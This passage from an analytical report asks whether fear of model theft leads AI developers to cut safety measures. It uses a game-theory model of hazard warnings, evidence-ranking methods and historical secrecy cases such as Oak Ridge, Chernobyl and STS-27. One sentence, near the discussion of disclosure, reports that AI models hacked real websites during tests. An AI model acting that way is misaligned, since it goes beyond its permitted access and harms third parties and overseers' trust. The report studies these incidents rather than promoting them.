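Outsiders have good reason to care about theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people who steal a model don't face the commercial, legal and reputational pressures that encourage its developer to release it safely. Developers may also underestimate the danger because they can't see governments' classified information about attackers.

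A firm can spend too little on security and still sacrifice too much safety for the sake of it. Turning away outside testers costs little, whereas protecting a data centre better takes a lot of money and, for some measures, years of work. A manager who wants to look serious about preventing theft may turn testers away even if that does less to stop a thief.

### When a warning helps a rival

Firms can also keep information from outsiders because they fear competitors rather than thieves. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and the company began helping defenders fix them. Competitors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model that could find such vulnerabilities.

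Ding uses a mathematical model to work out how often a laboratory would publish warnings like this. In the model, the rival reads a public warning and infers that the laboratory may have made progress. The model does not include hacking.

A laboratory has found proof of a hazard. It may be advanced, meaning that it has reached a technical milestone but a rival could still catch up, or it may be less advanced. It can publish a warning, which proves that the hazard is real but says nothing directly about the laboratory's progress. The rival then decides whether to speed up its own research. Take these made-up values:

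- **q = 0.6** is the probability that a laboratory with proof of a hazard is advanced.
- **u = 0.4** is how likely the rival must think it is that the laboratory is advanced before speeding up becomes worthwhile.
- **b = 1.4** is what the laboratory gains by reporting, because defenders can make an accident less likely or because someone rewards it.
- **K_H = 2** is what an advanced laboratory loses if the rival speeds up, and **K_L = 1** is what a less advanced one loses.
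- **C = 4** is the highest possible cost of preparing a report. The actual cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and C.

If x is the probability that the rival speeds up after a warning, a laboratory reports when the cost of doing so is below b − K_H·x or b − K_L·x, depending on how advanced the laboratory is.

If the rival never sped up, every laboratory would report 1.4/4 = 35% of hazards, and 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories. That is above the 40% threshold, so the rival would want to speed up. If the rival always sped up, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 and gain only 1.4 by reporting, so it would never report. Every warning would then come from a less advanced laboratory, and the rival would have no reason to speed up.

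The stable outcome lies in between, where exactly 40% of warnings come from advanced laboratories and the rival doesn't mind which it does. To find it, Ding calculates b†, the gain from reporting at which the rival would speed up after every warning:

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u) = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1)/0.2 = 2.8

x = b/b† = 1.4/2.8 = 0.5

If the rival speeds up after half of all warnings, advanced laboratories, which have the most to lose, report (1.4 − 2 × 0.5)/4 = 10% of hazards, and less advanced ones report (1.4 − 1 × 0.5)/4 = 22.5%. Defenders would then learn of 150 out of 1,000 hazards, compared with 350 if the rival never reacted.

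A public warning can still reduce the risk of an accident. If a laboratory's only reason for reporting is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, it will publish only when the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. With outside rewards for reporting, it may publish even when the danger is greater. Raising b from 1.4 to 1.75 would increase the number of warnings from 150 to about 188, but the rival would speed up after 62.5% of them instead of 50%.

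How strongly real companies react is uncertain. Ding says no one can tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also published some of the model's test results, so competitors didn't have to infer the model's abilities from the warning alone. But news of progress can evidently change what a competitor works on. OpenAI has reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

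A confidential channel to defenders would help. Suppose laboratories can choose between a public warning worth 1.4 and a confidential report worth only 1.2 because it reaches fewer defenders. Advanced laboratories would then report 30% of hazards, using both channels, and less advanced ones would report 32.5%, all in public. The rival would speed up after only 10% of public warnings. These results depend on the rival not seeing the confidential reports, so their recipients also need good security.

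## How can one tell whether a firm made this trade?

Fear of theft gives a firm some reasons to cut safety and some reasons not to, so incentives alone can't show what a particular firm did. That takes evidence about its decisions, and four questions help to sort it:

1. Did the people who made the decision fear theft or attack at the time?
2. Did they drop, delay or never adopt a specific precaution?
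3. Did the fear cause them to do so?
4. Did safety suffer, or did another measure make up the loss?

A firm cut safety because it feared being hacked only if the first three answers are yes and nothing else made up the loss.

### Working through the questions

For a firm to have made this trade, the people who decided to cut a precaution must have feared being hacked before they decided. A warning from the security team doesn't explain the decision if no manager read it. Every frontier AI developer has good reason to fear theft, so this fear is easy to establish at these companies and doesn't prove much about why they cut a precaution.

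The precaution has to be specific enough to tell when the firm dropped it. Anyone with the right records can check whether a company stopped sending new models to outside testers in March, but "the company became careless" is too vague to check. Precautions that a firm never adopted are harder to assess because nothing changed. One needs some sign that the firm would otherwise have adopted them, such as a written plan, a public promise or the usual practice of similar firms.

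A firm may lack a precaution for reasons unrelated to fear of theft. For 11 months, Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for some of its contractors' conversations with its models, 133 million exchanges in all, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same disclosure, explains that this traffic bypassed the filters because it was labelled "internal use". The known cause is therefore a labelling mistake.

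A firm can become less safe without having an accident, just as a locked fire exit is dangerous even in a building that never burns down. But a firm may also replace a precaution it removed. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its February 2026 risk report, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw those passages and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. At least one competent outside checker therefore still had the information. A replacement also has to address the same hazard as the original precaution. Hiring more staff to test a model only partly makes up for turning away outsiders if the staff all tend to miss the same faults.

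### Rival explanations

Whether fear caused the cut is usually the hardest question. At least five other explanations compete with it, and each predicts a somewhat different pattern:

| Explanation | When cuts happen | What they affect | What ends them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of theft | After breaches, or warnings of them | Whatever is easiest or most valuable to steal | Better security |
| Cost | When money or computing power is short | The most expensive precautions | A bigger budget |
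| Commercial speed | Before a launch, or after a rival's | The slowest precautions | A comfortable lead |
| Embarrassment | After bad results or bad press | Unflattering information, even if it is useless to a thief | Better results |
| Legal liability | After lawsuits or new laws | Written records and anything that looks like an admission | Legal protection |
| Technical difficulty | When a method stops working | Precautions that other firms struggle with too | A better method |

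The top row describes restrictions on access better than it describes hurrying. A firm that hurries because it fears theft will cut its slowest precautions, just as a firm competing for customers would. The two firms differ mainly in why they start hurrying and when they stop. The firm that feared theft can slow down once its weights are safe, but better security gives the firm competing for customers no reason to slow down.

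Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes restrictions on outside testing that have several possible explanations. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection that limits how many queries they can send. Axios blames the race to release models and the rising cost of computing. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says the problem is that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on their good side. His explanation shows why companies are able to limit testing but doesn't identify a motive for doing so.

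Fear of distillation could also lead a company to limit testers' queries. If paying customers get much higher limits than the testers had as soon as the model is released, distillation is a poor explanation, because customers can copy the model's answers too. Similarly, if a company withholds embarrassing details, citing security, but publishes flattering ones that would be just as useful to an attacker, embarrassment is the better explanation.

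Several explanations can also be true at once. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an outside review is worth 10 to a firm and costs 6 to run, and that the firm counts the risk of a leak as a further cost of 5. The total of 11 is more than the review is worth, so the firm cancels it. The firm would have kept the review if either the fear of a leak or the running cost had been absent, so both caused the cancellation. If the review cost 12 to run, the firm would have cancelled it even without the fear. Managers might write the same sincere memo about leaks in both cases, so even a sincere memo needs checking against what the firm would have done without the fear.

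### Ranking the evidence

Political scientists call this kind of detective work process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four kinds of test, which apply here as follows:

- A **straw in the wind** makes an explanation slightly more or less likely. A cut that comes soon after a breach is one.
- A **hoop test** can rule an explanation out but can't confirm it. If managers knew of no threat until after the cut, fear didn't cause it.
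- A **smoking gun** strongly supports an explanation, such as an email telling staff to cancel a safety review in case a reviewer leaks the weights. Its absence proves little, because a manager may have given the order in person.
- A **doubly decisive** test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Single tests rarely manage this, but several together sometimes can.

The strength of a clue depends on what else is known. Collier uses the example of a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dead man was carrying an unusual knife. The knife is nearly proof that he meant harm if nobody would normally carry one like it, but only suggestive if carrying one is just a little odd. Similarly, a memo that mentions security is weaker evidence at a company that cites security whenever it refuses anything.

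The main sources of evidence, from strongest to weakest, are:

1. **Internal documents from the time.** People usually write them to get something done, before they know what will go wrong. The most useful ones compare options and explain why the firm rejected the safer one.
2. **Sworn testimony.** Witnesses can face punishment for lying, but they may misremember or protect their employer. An admission that hurts the witness's own side deserves more trust, as when the head of Bayer CropScience told the US Congress that the company had invoked security partly to prevent a public debate.
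3. **Official inquiries.** Investigators can often demand documents and interview many people. But they usually set out to explain an accident, and may say little about the motive for a decision made years earlier.
4. **Statistical comparisons.** If firms that suffer a breach cut more tests than similar firms that don't, fear probably matters on average. It may still not be the reason at any particular firm.
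5. **Public statements of motive.** Protecting the public from thieves sounds better than saving money. A company may also hide a real fear of theft, because admitting it could reveal weak defences.
6. **Timing alone.** Many things happen around the time of a breach.

This order is only a starting point. A careful comparison of hundreds of firms can be worth more than one ambiguous email.

The evidence on all four questions leads to one of three verdicts:

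- **Established** means that there is strong evidence on every question, normally including at least one of the top three sources, and that no rival explanation would have been enough without the fear.
- **Plausible** means that there is good evidence of both the fear and the cut, and that something more than timing connects them. A rival explanation may still be right, or the effect on safety may be unclear.
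- **Unsupported** means that evidence of the fear or the cut is missing, that only timing connects them, that a rival explains the cut better, or that another measure made up the loss.

An unsupported claim may still be true if the evidence is simply missing.

### How much can timing prove?

Suppose that fear of theft causes 20% of all safety cuts, and that 40% of those cuts come soon after a breach. Suppose also that 15% of the other cuts come soon after a breach by coincidence.

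Out of 1,000 cuts, fear would then drive 200, and 80 of those would come soon after a breach. Of the other 800, 120 would also come soon after a breach. If all that is known about a cut is that it followed a breach, the probability that fear drove it is therefore

80 / (80 + 120) = 40%.

The timing doubles the probability that fear of hacking caused the cut, from 20% to 40%, but another cause is still more likely. Without other evidence, the verdict is "unsupported".

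The result depends heavily on the share of cuts that fear is assumed to drive. If that share is 5%, the timing raises the probability to 12%, and if it is half, the probability rises to 73%. The timing is also weaker evidence when breaches are common. If 35% of cuts made for other reasons came soon after a breach, the probability would rise only from 20% to 22%.

Stronger evidence changes the probability much more. Suppose investigators then find an internal memo ordering the cut to prevent theft. If such a memo turns up in 30% of cases where fear was the cause and 2% of cases where it wasn't, the probability rises from 40% to 91%. This assumes that the memo and the earlier clue are independent, so two newspaper reports of the same breach would count as one clue.

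*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) discusses how to apply Bayesian reasoning to single cases. The arithmetic is easy, but nobody has counted how often AI developers cut safety for each reason, so any starting probability would be a guess.

### Which cases come to light?

Officials investigate disasters, but they rarely look into cases where a firm weakened a safeguard and never ended up needing it, or where a security measure prevented an accident. If a burglar alarm wakes the staff in time to put out a small fire, there may be no inquiry or record. Well-documented cases are therefore a poor guide to how often fear of theft makes firms less safe.

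Suppose that 1,000 factories tighten their security, and 100 of them weaken a safeguard in the process. If 5% of those 100 and 1% of the other 900 have a serious accident, officials will investigate 5 accidents at factories that weakened a safeguard and 9 at the others. About 36% of the investigations will involve a factory that weakened a safeguard, although only 10% of all the factories did so. Officials will not investigate the 95 factories that weakened a safeguard but had no serious accident.

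Much of the evidence about AI developers depends on what each company chooses to disclose. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's August 2026 risk report modestly good news if it covers most of what went wrong, but bad news if it covers only a small part. A company that admits more mistakes can also look worse than one that keeps quiet. And a company may not know about all of its own failures. According to KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, Anthropic found three cases of its models hacking real websites during tests only after trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records, and it later disclosed a fourth that it had missed.

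A study that included every firm, whether or not it had an accident, would largely avoid the problem. This would be difficult for frontier AI, because only a few firms develop it and they keep most of their decisions private.

### What to collect from AI developers

Several kinds of record can help answer the four questions. One is the system card, a document that a developer publishes about a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

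| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Dated versions of safety frameworks | Which promises a developer changed, and when | Whether it kept them, or its real reason for changing them |
| System cards | Which tests it reports for each model | Why a test is missing |
| Risk reports and their redaction notes | Known failures, and where the developer removed text | Failures that it hid or never noticed |
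| Reviewers' access terms | What outsiders could see and publish | Why the developer chose those terms |
| Staff accounts | Private fears and abandoned plans | What happened in teams that the person couldn't see |
| Legal filings | Formal statements about risk, and sometimes internal documents | Whether a risk affected a particular decision |

Anthropic's records show both the value and the limits of these sources. Anthropic (2026) keeps old versions of its safety framework online, some with the changes marked, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a log that gives reasons for many of the changes. In October 2024, the company extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. This reason has nothing to do with theft, but a company's public reason may not be its real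 one. Anthropic also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, so a written promise doesn't prove that the company kept it.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the company's former safety goals with their original wording and dates. Readers can use it to tell whether Anthropic met a goal or weakened it.

Risk reports contain more about what went wrong, but outsiders can't easily check them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they still depend largely on the company's own account. Constantin reports that Anthropic has revised its account, downgrading a February verdict in its August 2026 report.

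Redaction notes show that text is missing, but they may not explain why. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic says it redacted some text because it could have helped people misuse AI, and some because it was commercially sensitive. Only the first reason is clearly about people who mean to do harm, and a general note like this doesn't show which reason applies to which passage. In the contents list of its February 2026 report, Anthropic marks a whole appendix as redacted, just before the appendix on protecting model weights. That position is at best weak evidence that the redacted appendix is also about security.

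Readers can better judge how far to trust an outside review if they know what the reviewers were allowed to see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and that the company could have redacted their review or stopped them publishing it. Anthropic did neither, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments. Reviewers who know a company has a veto may still write more cautiously. Readers also can't tell from these terms whether the company limited access because it feared a leak or for some other reason, such as saving staff time.

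Staff may know why a company cut a precaution, but their accounts may be biased if they have a grudge against the company or own shares in it. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its safety policy anonymously and promises not to use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public. Silence from its staff is therefore slightly more reassuring than silence from staff whose employer forbids them to speak. But it is little reassurance if the company restricts information so tightly that few employees would know about a cut.

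Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document a company gives US regulators before it sells shares to the public (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk, so these filings tend to list every risk the lawyers can think of. A warning about theft in an S-1 would be some evidence that the company feared it, but very weak evidence that the fear changed a decision. Lawsuits can be more useful because a court may force a company to hand over its internal emails, but until that happens the accusations are only one side's account.

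## Did military secrecy make dangerous work more dangerous?

AI developers keep most of their decisions private, but people have had decades to describe what happened inside last century's secret military projects. The governments running those projects feared foreign spies, and mistakes could kill people. Four of the projects, between the 1920s and 1988, left people without information or tests that might have revealed a danger, though how much secrecy was to blame varied.

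### Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, which can fuel an atomic bomb, from the much more common uranium-238. The bomb's designers worked at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The physicist Richard Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that the US Army wanted to keep the designers' knowledge there. Senior people at Oak Ridge knew that they were separating uranium but not exactly how the bomb would work. The workers under them didn't know what they were working on.

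This mattered because enough uranium-235 in one place can start a chain reaction. When a nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The uranium becomes **critical** when each split causes one more on average and the reaction sustains itself. Water makes this much easier because it slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are better at splitting uranium-235. A tank of uranium solution can therefore go critical with far less uranium than a bomb needs. The radiation could kill everyone nearby, though there would be no explosion large enough to destroy a city.

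The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb would take, about 20 kilograms in Feynman's telling. It saw no danger because the plant would never hold that much. But it did not know that uranium dissolved in water is dangerous in much smaller amounts, which Feynman puts at less than a tenth as much, and perhaps a hundredth.

Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, discovered the problem when he went to Oak Ridge to find out why the plant kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong. The Army at first refused to let him go, but he insisted. At the plant he saw workers wheeling along a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material in the same way. Feynman then toured the plant and found that things were worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room, but not the second stack on the other side of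 the wall. The simple remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to keep the boxes further apart.

A colonel wanted Feynman to give the plant these rules without explaining how neutrons behave. Feynman replied that nobody could follow the rules reliably without understanding them. On the instructions of Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, he added that the laboratory would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain them. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed.

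Oak Ridge then set up small groups to make their own calculations. Engineers designed a new plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. When they showed Feynman the blueprints, he couldn't tell whether one symbol meant a valve or a window, so he pointed at it and asked what would happen if the valve stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found a fault they had missed.

Feynman told this story years later, in a talk full of jokes, and it flatters him. Other records fit the story without confirming it. The Nuclear Museum counts 62 deaths across the whole bomb project between January 1943 and June 1945, and puts the project's accident record about 62% below that of private industry, so the Army did not neglect safety in general. The Isegoria blog post *Uranium is toxic as well as radioactive* quotes what appears to be the memoir of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project.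 The quoted passage lists eight deaths in plant operations up to the end of 1946: five from electrocution and the others from gas, burns and a fall. None died in a chain reaction. We would expect this if Feynman's warning came in time, but also if the danger was smaller than he thought.

The main alternative explanation to secrecy is ignorance, since the officers who judged the plant safe did not themselves know how water affected the danger. But Feynman calls the missing facts elementary at Los Alamos, and the Army's policy kept the people who knew them away from the people who needed them. The policy was deliberate. Groves told a Senate committee in 1946 that withholding information from scientists might prevent their best work, but that military security mattered more, according to *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*.

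It is therefore plausible that fear of spies made Oak Ridge less safe until the colonel relented, but one man's memory of the near miss is not enough to establish it. Withholding information from Oak Ridge reduced the number of people who could talk, but it did nothing about a spy at Los Alamos, where the Army had gathered all the knowledge. Feynman's colleague Klaus Fuchs was such a spy, and he carried secrets out of the laboratory in a car that Feynman once borrowed from him.

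### Leningrad and Chernobyl

The Soviet Union's RBMK reactors had two weaknesses that made them hard to control. Graphite slowed the neutrons, while water cooled the reactor and absorbed some neutrons. Steam absorbed fewer neutrons than water, so under some conditions boiling sped up the reaction, which boiled still more water. The second weakness was in the control rods, which operators lowered to slow the reaction. Most rods had a section of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor and could briefly speed up the reaction there before the rod slowed it.

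On 30 November 1975, operators at the Leningrad plant disconnected the wrong turbine generator, and the reactor shut down. Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, builds up in a reactor that has just stopped and makes the reactor difficult to restart. The operators pulled out nearly all the control rods to overcome this effect. One part of the reactor then overheated, a fuel channel burst, and radioactive material escaped over the surrounding region. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) gives estimates of the release from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies.

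Officials blamed the Leningrad accident on a manufacturing defect in a reactor channel. In 1991 a Soviet commission found this explanation unconvincing and said that the people in charge of running RBMK plants had never learned the real causes. *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992) includes the commission's report, along with the conclusion of the IAEA's own experts that the operators at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident.

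The Chernobyl plant belonged to the power ministry, but the Leningrad plant belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a deliberately uninformative name for the ministry that ran the nuclear weapons programme. According to Yusov and colleagues, the weapons ministry investigated the accident itself and would not let power ministry officials read the files, although the power ministry was about to start running the same type of reactor. An engineer from Chernobyl who was training at Leningrad asked to see the shift log the day after the accident, but the plant's director had forbidden staff to share it with anyone from the power ministry.

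Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, during a test at low power. Xenon had again built up, and the operators had again withdrawn almost all the control rods. The IAEA isn't certain what started the final power surge, but thinks lowering the rods probably contributed decisively.

Other plants did receive some of the lessons of 1975. The operating rules afterwards required the equivalent of at least 15 control rods to remain in the reactor. But the Chernobyl operators seem to have thought the rule was mainly meant to keep power evenly spread. They apparently didn't realise that with too few rods in place, steam could make the reaction run away. They broke the rule, as Feynman had predicted people would when they didn't understand the reason for a rule.

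Better information might not have been enough, though. In 1983, engineers starting up a reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, discovered that lowering the control rods could speed up the reaction. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and promised to change the design, but never changed it. The plants did not adopt the precautions that the designer recommended in the meantime. The IAEA's experts report a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

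The weapons ministry had good reason to fear foreign spies, but there is little sign that this fear determined what it said about the Leningrad accident. Embarrassment better explains why it falsely blamed a faulty tube, since a faulty reactor would have reflected badly on the whole programme rather than on one factory. Yusov and colleagues describe operators who broke the rules to avoid losing output and bonuses. This pressure to produce electricity helps to explain the accident but not the silence that followed.

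The best evidence about motive comes from the civilian side of the industry. In *Chernobyl Notebook*, Medvedev (1989) recalls that the power ministry, where he worked, restricted details of the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to an internal bulletin. Lower-ranking staff got only fragments that did not contradict the official line that nuclear power was safe. Newspapers around the world had already reported the accident, so the ministry can't have been trying to keep it from American spies. Medvedev also recalls that officials took sensible warnings as attacks on the prestige of science.

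Secrecy about a 1957 nuclear waste explosion in the Urals had a similar effect. Western intelligence agencies knew about the disaster well before the public did, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia's 'Three Mile Island'?*. The weapons ministry confirmed it only in 1989, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. The ministry may still have hoped to keep the news from foreigners, but for years the secrecy mainly kept it from Soviet citizens.

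An official inquiry documents that the lessons of the Leningrad reactor accident did not reach Chernobyl, but the claim that fear of spying was the reason is unsupported. Military secrecy did make the truth easier to hide. However, the power ministry also hid bad news, although it had no weapons secrets to protect, so the weapons ministry would probably have done the same without any fear of spies.

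### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14, the US Navy's standard submarine torpedo at the start of the war with Japan, ran about 10 feet deeper than its setting. Its exploder, the Mark 6, could also go off too early or not at all. The Mark 6 was meant to sense a ship's magnetism and set off the warhead beneath the hull, where one explosion could break the ship in two. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy started the project in 1922 and developed the device in extreme secrecy. Hackaday's *The Mark 14 Torpedo* (2020) recounts that the Navy never printed the manual and that it locked the original in a safe.

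Realistic torpedo tests are a precaution, because a crew that fires a dud may reveal its position to an armed enemy and gain nothing. Still, a dud is not an accident in the same sense as a reactor explosion.

In 1926 the Navy fired two torpedoes with the experimental exploder at an old submarine. One sank it and the other passed underneath without exploding, according to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*. Two shots were too few to show whether the exploder was reliable. An exploder that worked nine times in ten would produce one success and one failure 18% of the time, and one that worked only three times in ten would do so 42% of the time. If the exploder failed four times in ten, ten more shots in realistic conditions would have given the Navy a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure.

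A former counterintelligence officer, writing for ClearanceJobs, blames secrecy for the poor tests. In this account, the Navy tested the exploder only in the cold Atlantic to limit how many people knew about it, so it missed faults that appeared in the warm Pacific. The article cites no records, and it explains the fault less clearly than the lesson it draws about secrecy.

There is better evidence that the Navy was saving money. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, at a time when a new car cost $700, according to World War II Database's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo*. Torpedoes were also scarce. In 1937 the Navy's torpedo station employed 3,000 people in three shifts and produced 1.5 torpedoes a day. For exercises, the Navy replaced the warhead with a water-filled one so that the torpedo would float back up for reuse. These exercises therefore tested neither the warhead nor the exploder. Council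 of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* adds that crews set the torpedoes to pass beneath the target ship to avoid damaging it. This made it hard to notice that the torpedoes ran too deep.

The depth fault helps separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of saving torpedoes. The Navy had no reason to avoid checking how deep its torpedoes ran just because its magnetic exploder was secret, yet the depth fault also lasted until the war. Saving torpedoes was enough to hide that fault, and would probably have hidden the exploder's faults even without secrecy.

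Skipping live torpedo tests to save money was a false economy. Ten live shots would have cost about $100,000. In 1942 American submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes, worth more than $14 million at the same price. Defense Media Network reports that the submarines sank 109 ships, according to Japanese records examined after the war. Many of the other torpedoes would have missed anyway, but some clearly failed because they were faulty.

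The faults were fixed slowly even in wartime, when crews were firing live torpedoes every week. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the design, was slow to accept the crews' reports. According to the naval weapons reference site NavWeaps, the Navy officially announced the depth fault only in August 1942, ordered crews to disable the magnetic exploder in June 1943, and finished correcting the separate contact exploder that September. Long before they were ordered to, many captains were switching off the magnetic exploder once they were out of sight of land. NavWeaps attributes much of the failure to peacetime cost-cutting, but also blames secrecy, poor communication and the Bureau's reluctance to accept evidence.

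Cost alone would probably have prevented adequate live testing, so the claim that secrecy prevented it is unsupported. Secrecy plausibly made the exploder less reliable by keeping the manual from crews, because saving money is a poor reason to lock the only copy in a safe. But the manual's writers believed the exploder worked, so it would not have revealed the exploder's design faults and might have helped only with maintenance.

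### Space shuttle flight STS-27

On 2 December 1988 the space shuttle Atlantis carried a secret cargo into orbit for the US Defense Department. The cargo was the first of a new series of spy satellites that used radar to watch the ground in any weather, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Secret Space Shuttles*. NASA's fact page on the flight, *STS-27*, still lists the shuttle's launch weight and altitude as classified.

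About 85 seconds after launch, a piece of material broke off one of the booster rockets and struck the tiles that protect the shuttle from the heat of re-entry. Controllers noticed the debris in a video of the launch and asked the crew to inspect the tiles with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. The astronauts saw long white streaks and at least one missing tile, and the commander, Robert Gibson, expected them all to die.

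The mission's security rules forbade the crew to send pictures to the ground, but Big Think reports that the Defense Department agreed to a compromise, a slow encrypted video that showed only the underside of the shuttle. The pictures were so poor that the controllers took the damage for a trick of the light and told the crew that it wasn't serious, according to AmericaSpace's *‘Dying All Tensed-Up’* (2018). Gibson was furious. During re-entry he watched a gauge that would show if one wing began to burn through. If it did, he expected to have about a minute left to tell the controllers what he thought of their analysis.

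Atlantis landed safely on 6 December with more than 700 damaged tiles. Engineers who met it on the runway were astonished by the damage.

The case for blaming security is stronger here than for the torpedo, because a specific rule, meant to protect a satellite from foreign intelligence, kept safety staff from seeing clear pictures. The rule may have protected very little. The crew had released the satellite the day before, and a picture of tiles on the shuttle's underside would not have shown what the satellite could do. If the Defense Department had made an exception for clear pictures of the tiles alone, it might have kept its secret and still let the controllers judge the damage properly.

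Better pictures might not have made the crew safer. A child of one of the astronauts, writing for Rebellion Research, points out that there was no space station to shelter in and no second shuttle ready to rescue them. The controllers might have looked for a gentler way to bring Atlantis down, but none of the accounts describes a plan that would have worked. Even with good pictures, they might have played down the damage because they wanted to believe the shuttle was safe. Most of the story comes from the astronauts' recollections. Fear of spying plausibly deprived the flight of a safety precaution, but the effect on its chances of a safe return is uncertain.

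In February 2003, another shuttle, Columbia, broke up on re-entry after debris had struck it during launch. All seven people on board died. Secrecy about STS-27 probably didn't keep NASA from learning about the danger in time, because encryption affected only what the controllers saw during the flight. After the landing, NASA could examine the damaged shuttle itself, and a review team traced the debris to a change in how the booster's material was made. Columbia was on an ordinary science mission, and managers still underestimated the damage. Poor pictures in 1988 can't explain that mistake, although a clear image of the tiles might have left a stronger impression on the people who had dismissed Gibson's warning.

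### How far do these cases apply to companies?

In these cases governments set the secrecy rules, and both company and government employees had to follow them. Company managers attended Feynman's meeting at Oak Ridge, but an Army colonel decided what they were allowed to hear. NASA's controllers needed the Defense Department's agreement before they could see even a poor picture. Neither group could decide for itself that the danger of an accident outweighed the danger of a leak.

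A private firm writes most of its own security rules and can quickly make exceptions to them. It may also lose customers or face lawsuits if the rules contribute to an accident. But no general can order it to warn a competitor that runs the same kind of equipment. Oak Ridge and STS-27 are therefore good evidence of how a security rule can keep information about a danger from the people who need it, but much weaker evidence of how often a company would choose such a rule.

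RAND thought a frontier AI developer would probably need government help with its defences to reach SL5. If a developer accepted government secrecy rules in return for that help, the comparison would become closer. Its managers might then be in the same position as the contractors at Oak Ridge, who were responsible for a dangerous plant but could not decide who was allowed to know how it worked.

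## When have companies used security to withhold hazard information?

Unlike the contractors at Oak Ridge, a private chemical company can largely decide what to tell its neighbours. It also has commercial reasons to keep quiet, because people who learn about a danger may sue or demand a safer process. In the United States, anti-terrorism laws have sometimes given companies a respectable reason to withhold information they already wanted to keep secret.

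### Worst-case scenarios

The US Clean Air Act requires plants with large stocks of very dangerous chemicals to estimate how far a worst-case release could spread and how many people it could reach. *Testimony of John S. Bresland* (2009) reports that the worst case for Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, was a release of 200,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate (MIC), the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984.

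The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) planned to put these scenarios on the internet. The FBI objected that terrorists could anonymously search a database of targets and death tolls, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *EPA Issues Worst Case Scenario Regulations*. The dispute led the U.S. Congress to pass the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). The law restricted public access for a year while the government assessed the risk and wrote permanent rules, according to an EPA fact sheet. FindLaw's *Don’t Forget Public Meeting For Risk Management Plans* notes that the law also required plants to hold a public meeting by February 2000, so neighbours could still ask questions.

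The EPA and Department of Justice then issued a rule that let people see the scenarios but kept them offline. Anyone can read them on paper in a federal reading room and take notes, but can't copy them. Readers can see the scenarios for only ten plants a month outside their own area. After the September 2001 attacks, the EPA also removed the parts of the plants' safety plans that were still on its website, such as accident histories.

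A worst-case scenario can help a family living near a chlorine tank decide whether to move, or to press the owner to store less chlorine, but it can also help a terrorist choose the tank that would kill the most people. The reading rooms hinder terrorists more than neighbours, because a terrorist would like to compare thousands of plants and a neighbour needs information about only one. However, a neighbour who has to travel to a reading room may not bother.

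Secrecy can also leave a plant easier to attack. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) argues that revealing a target's weaknesses can do more good than harm if its owner would otherwise leave it poorly defended. For example, published government reports on weak defences at nuclear power plants helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* warns that restricting information, though perhaps the cheapest defence against terrorists, makes plant owners less accountable. Owners can also reduce the danger itself by storing less of a chemical or replacing it, as some did after 2001.

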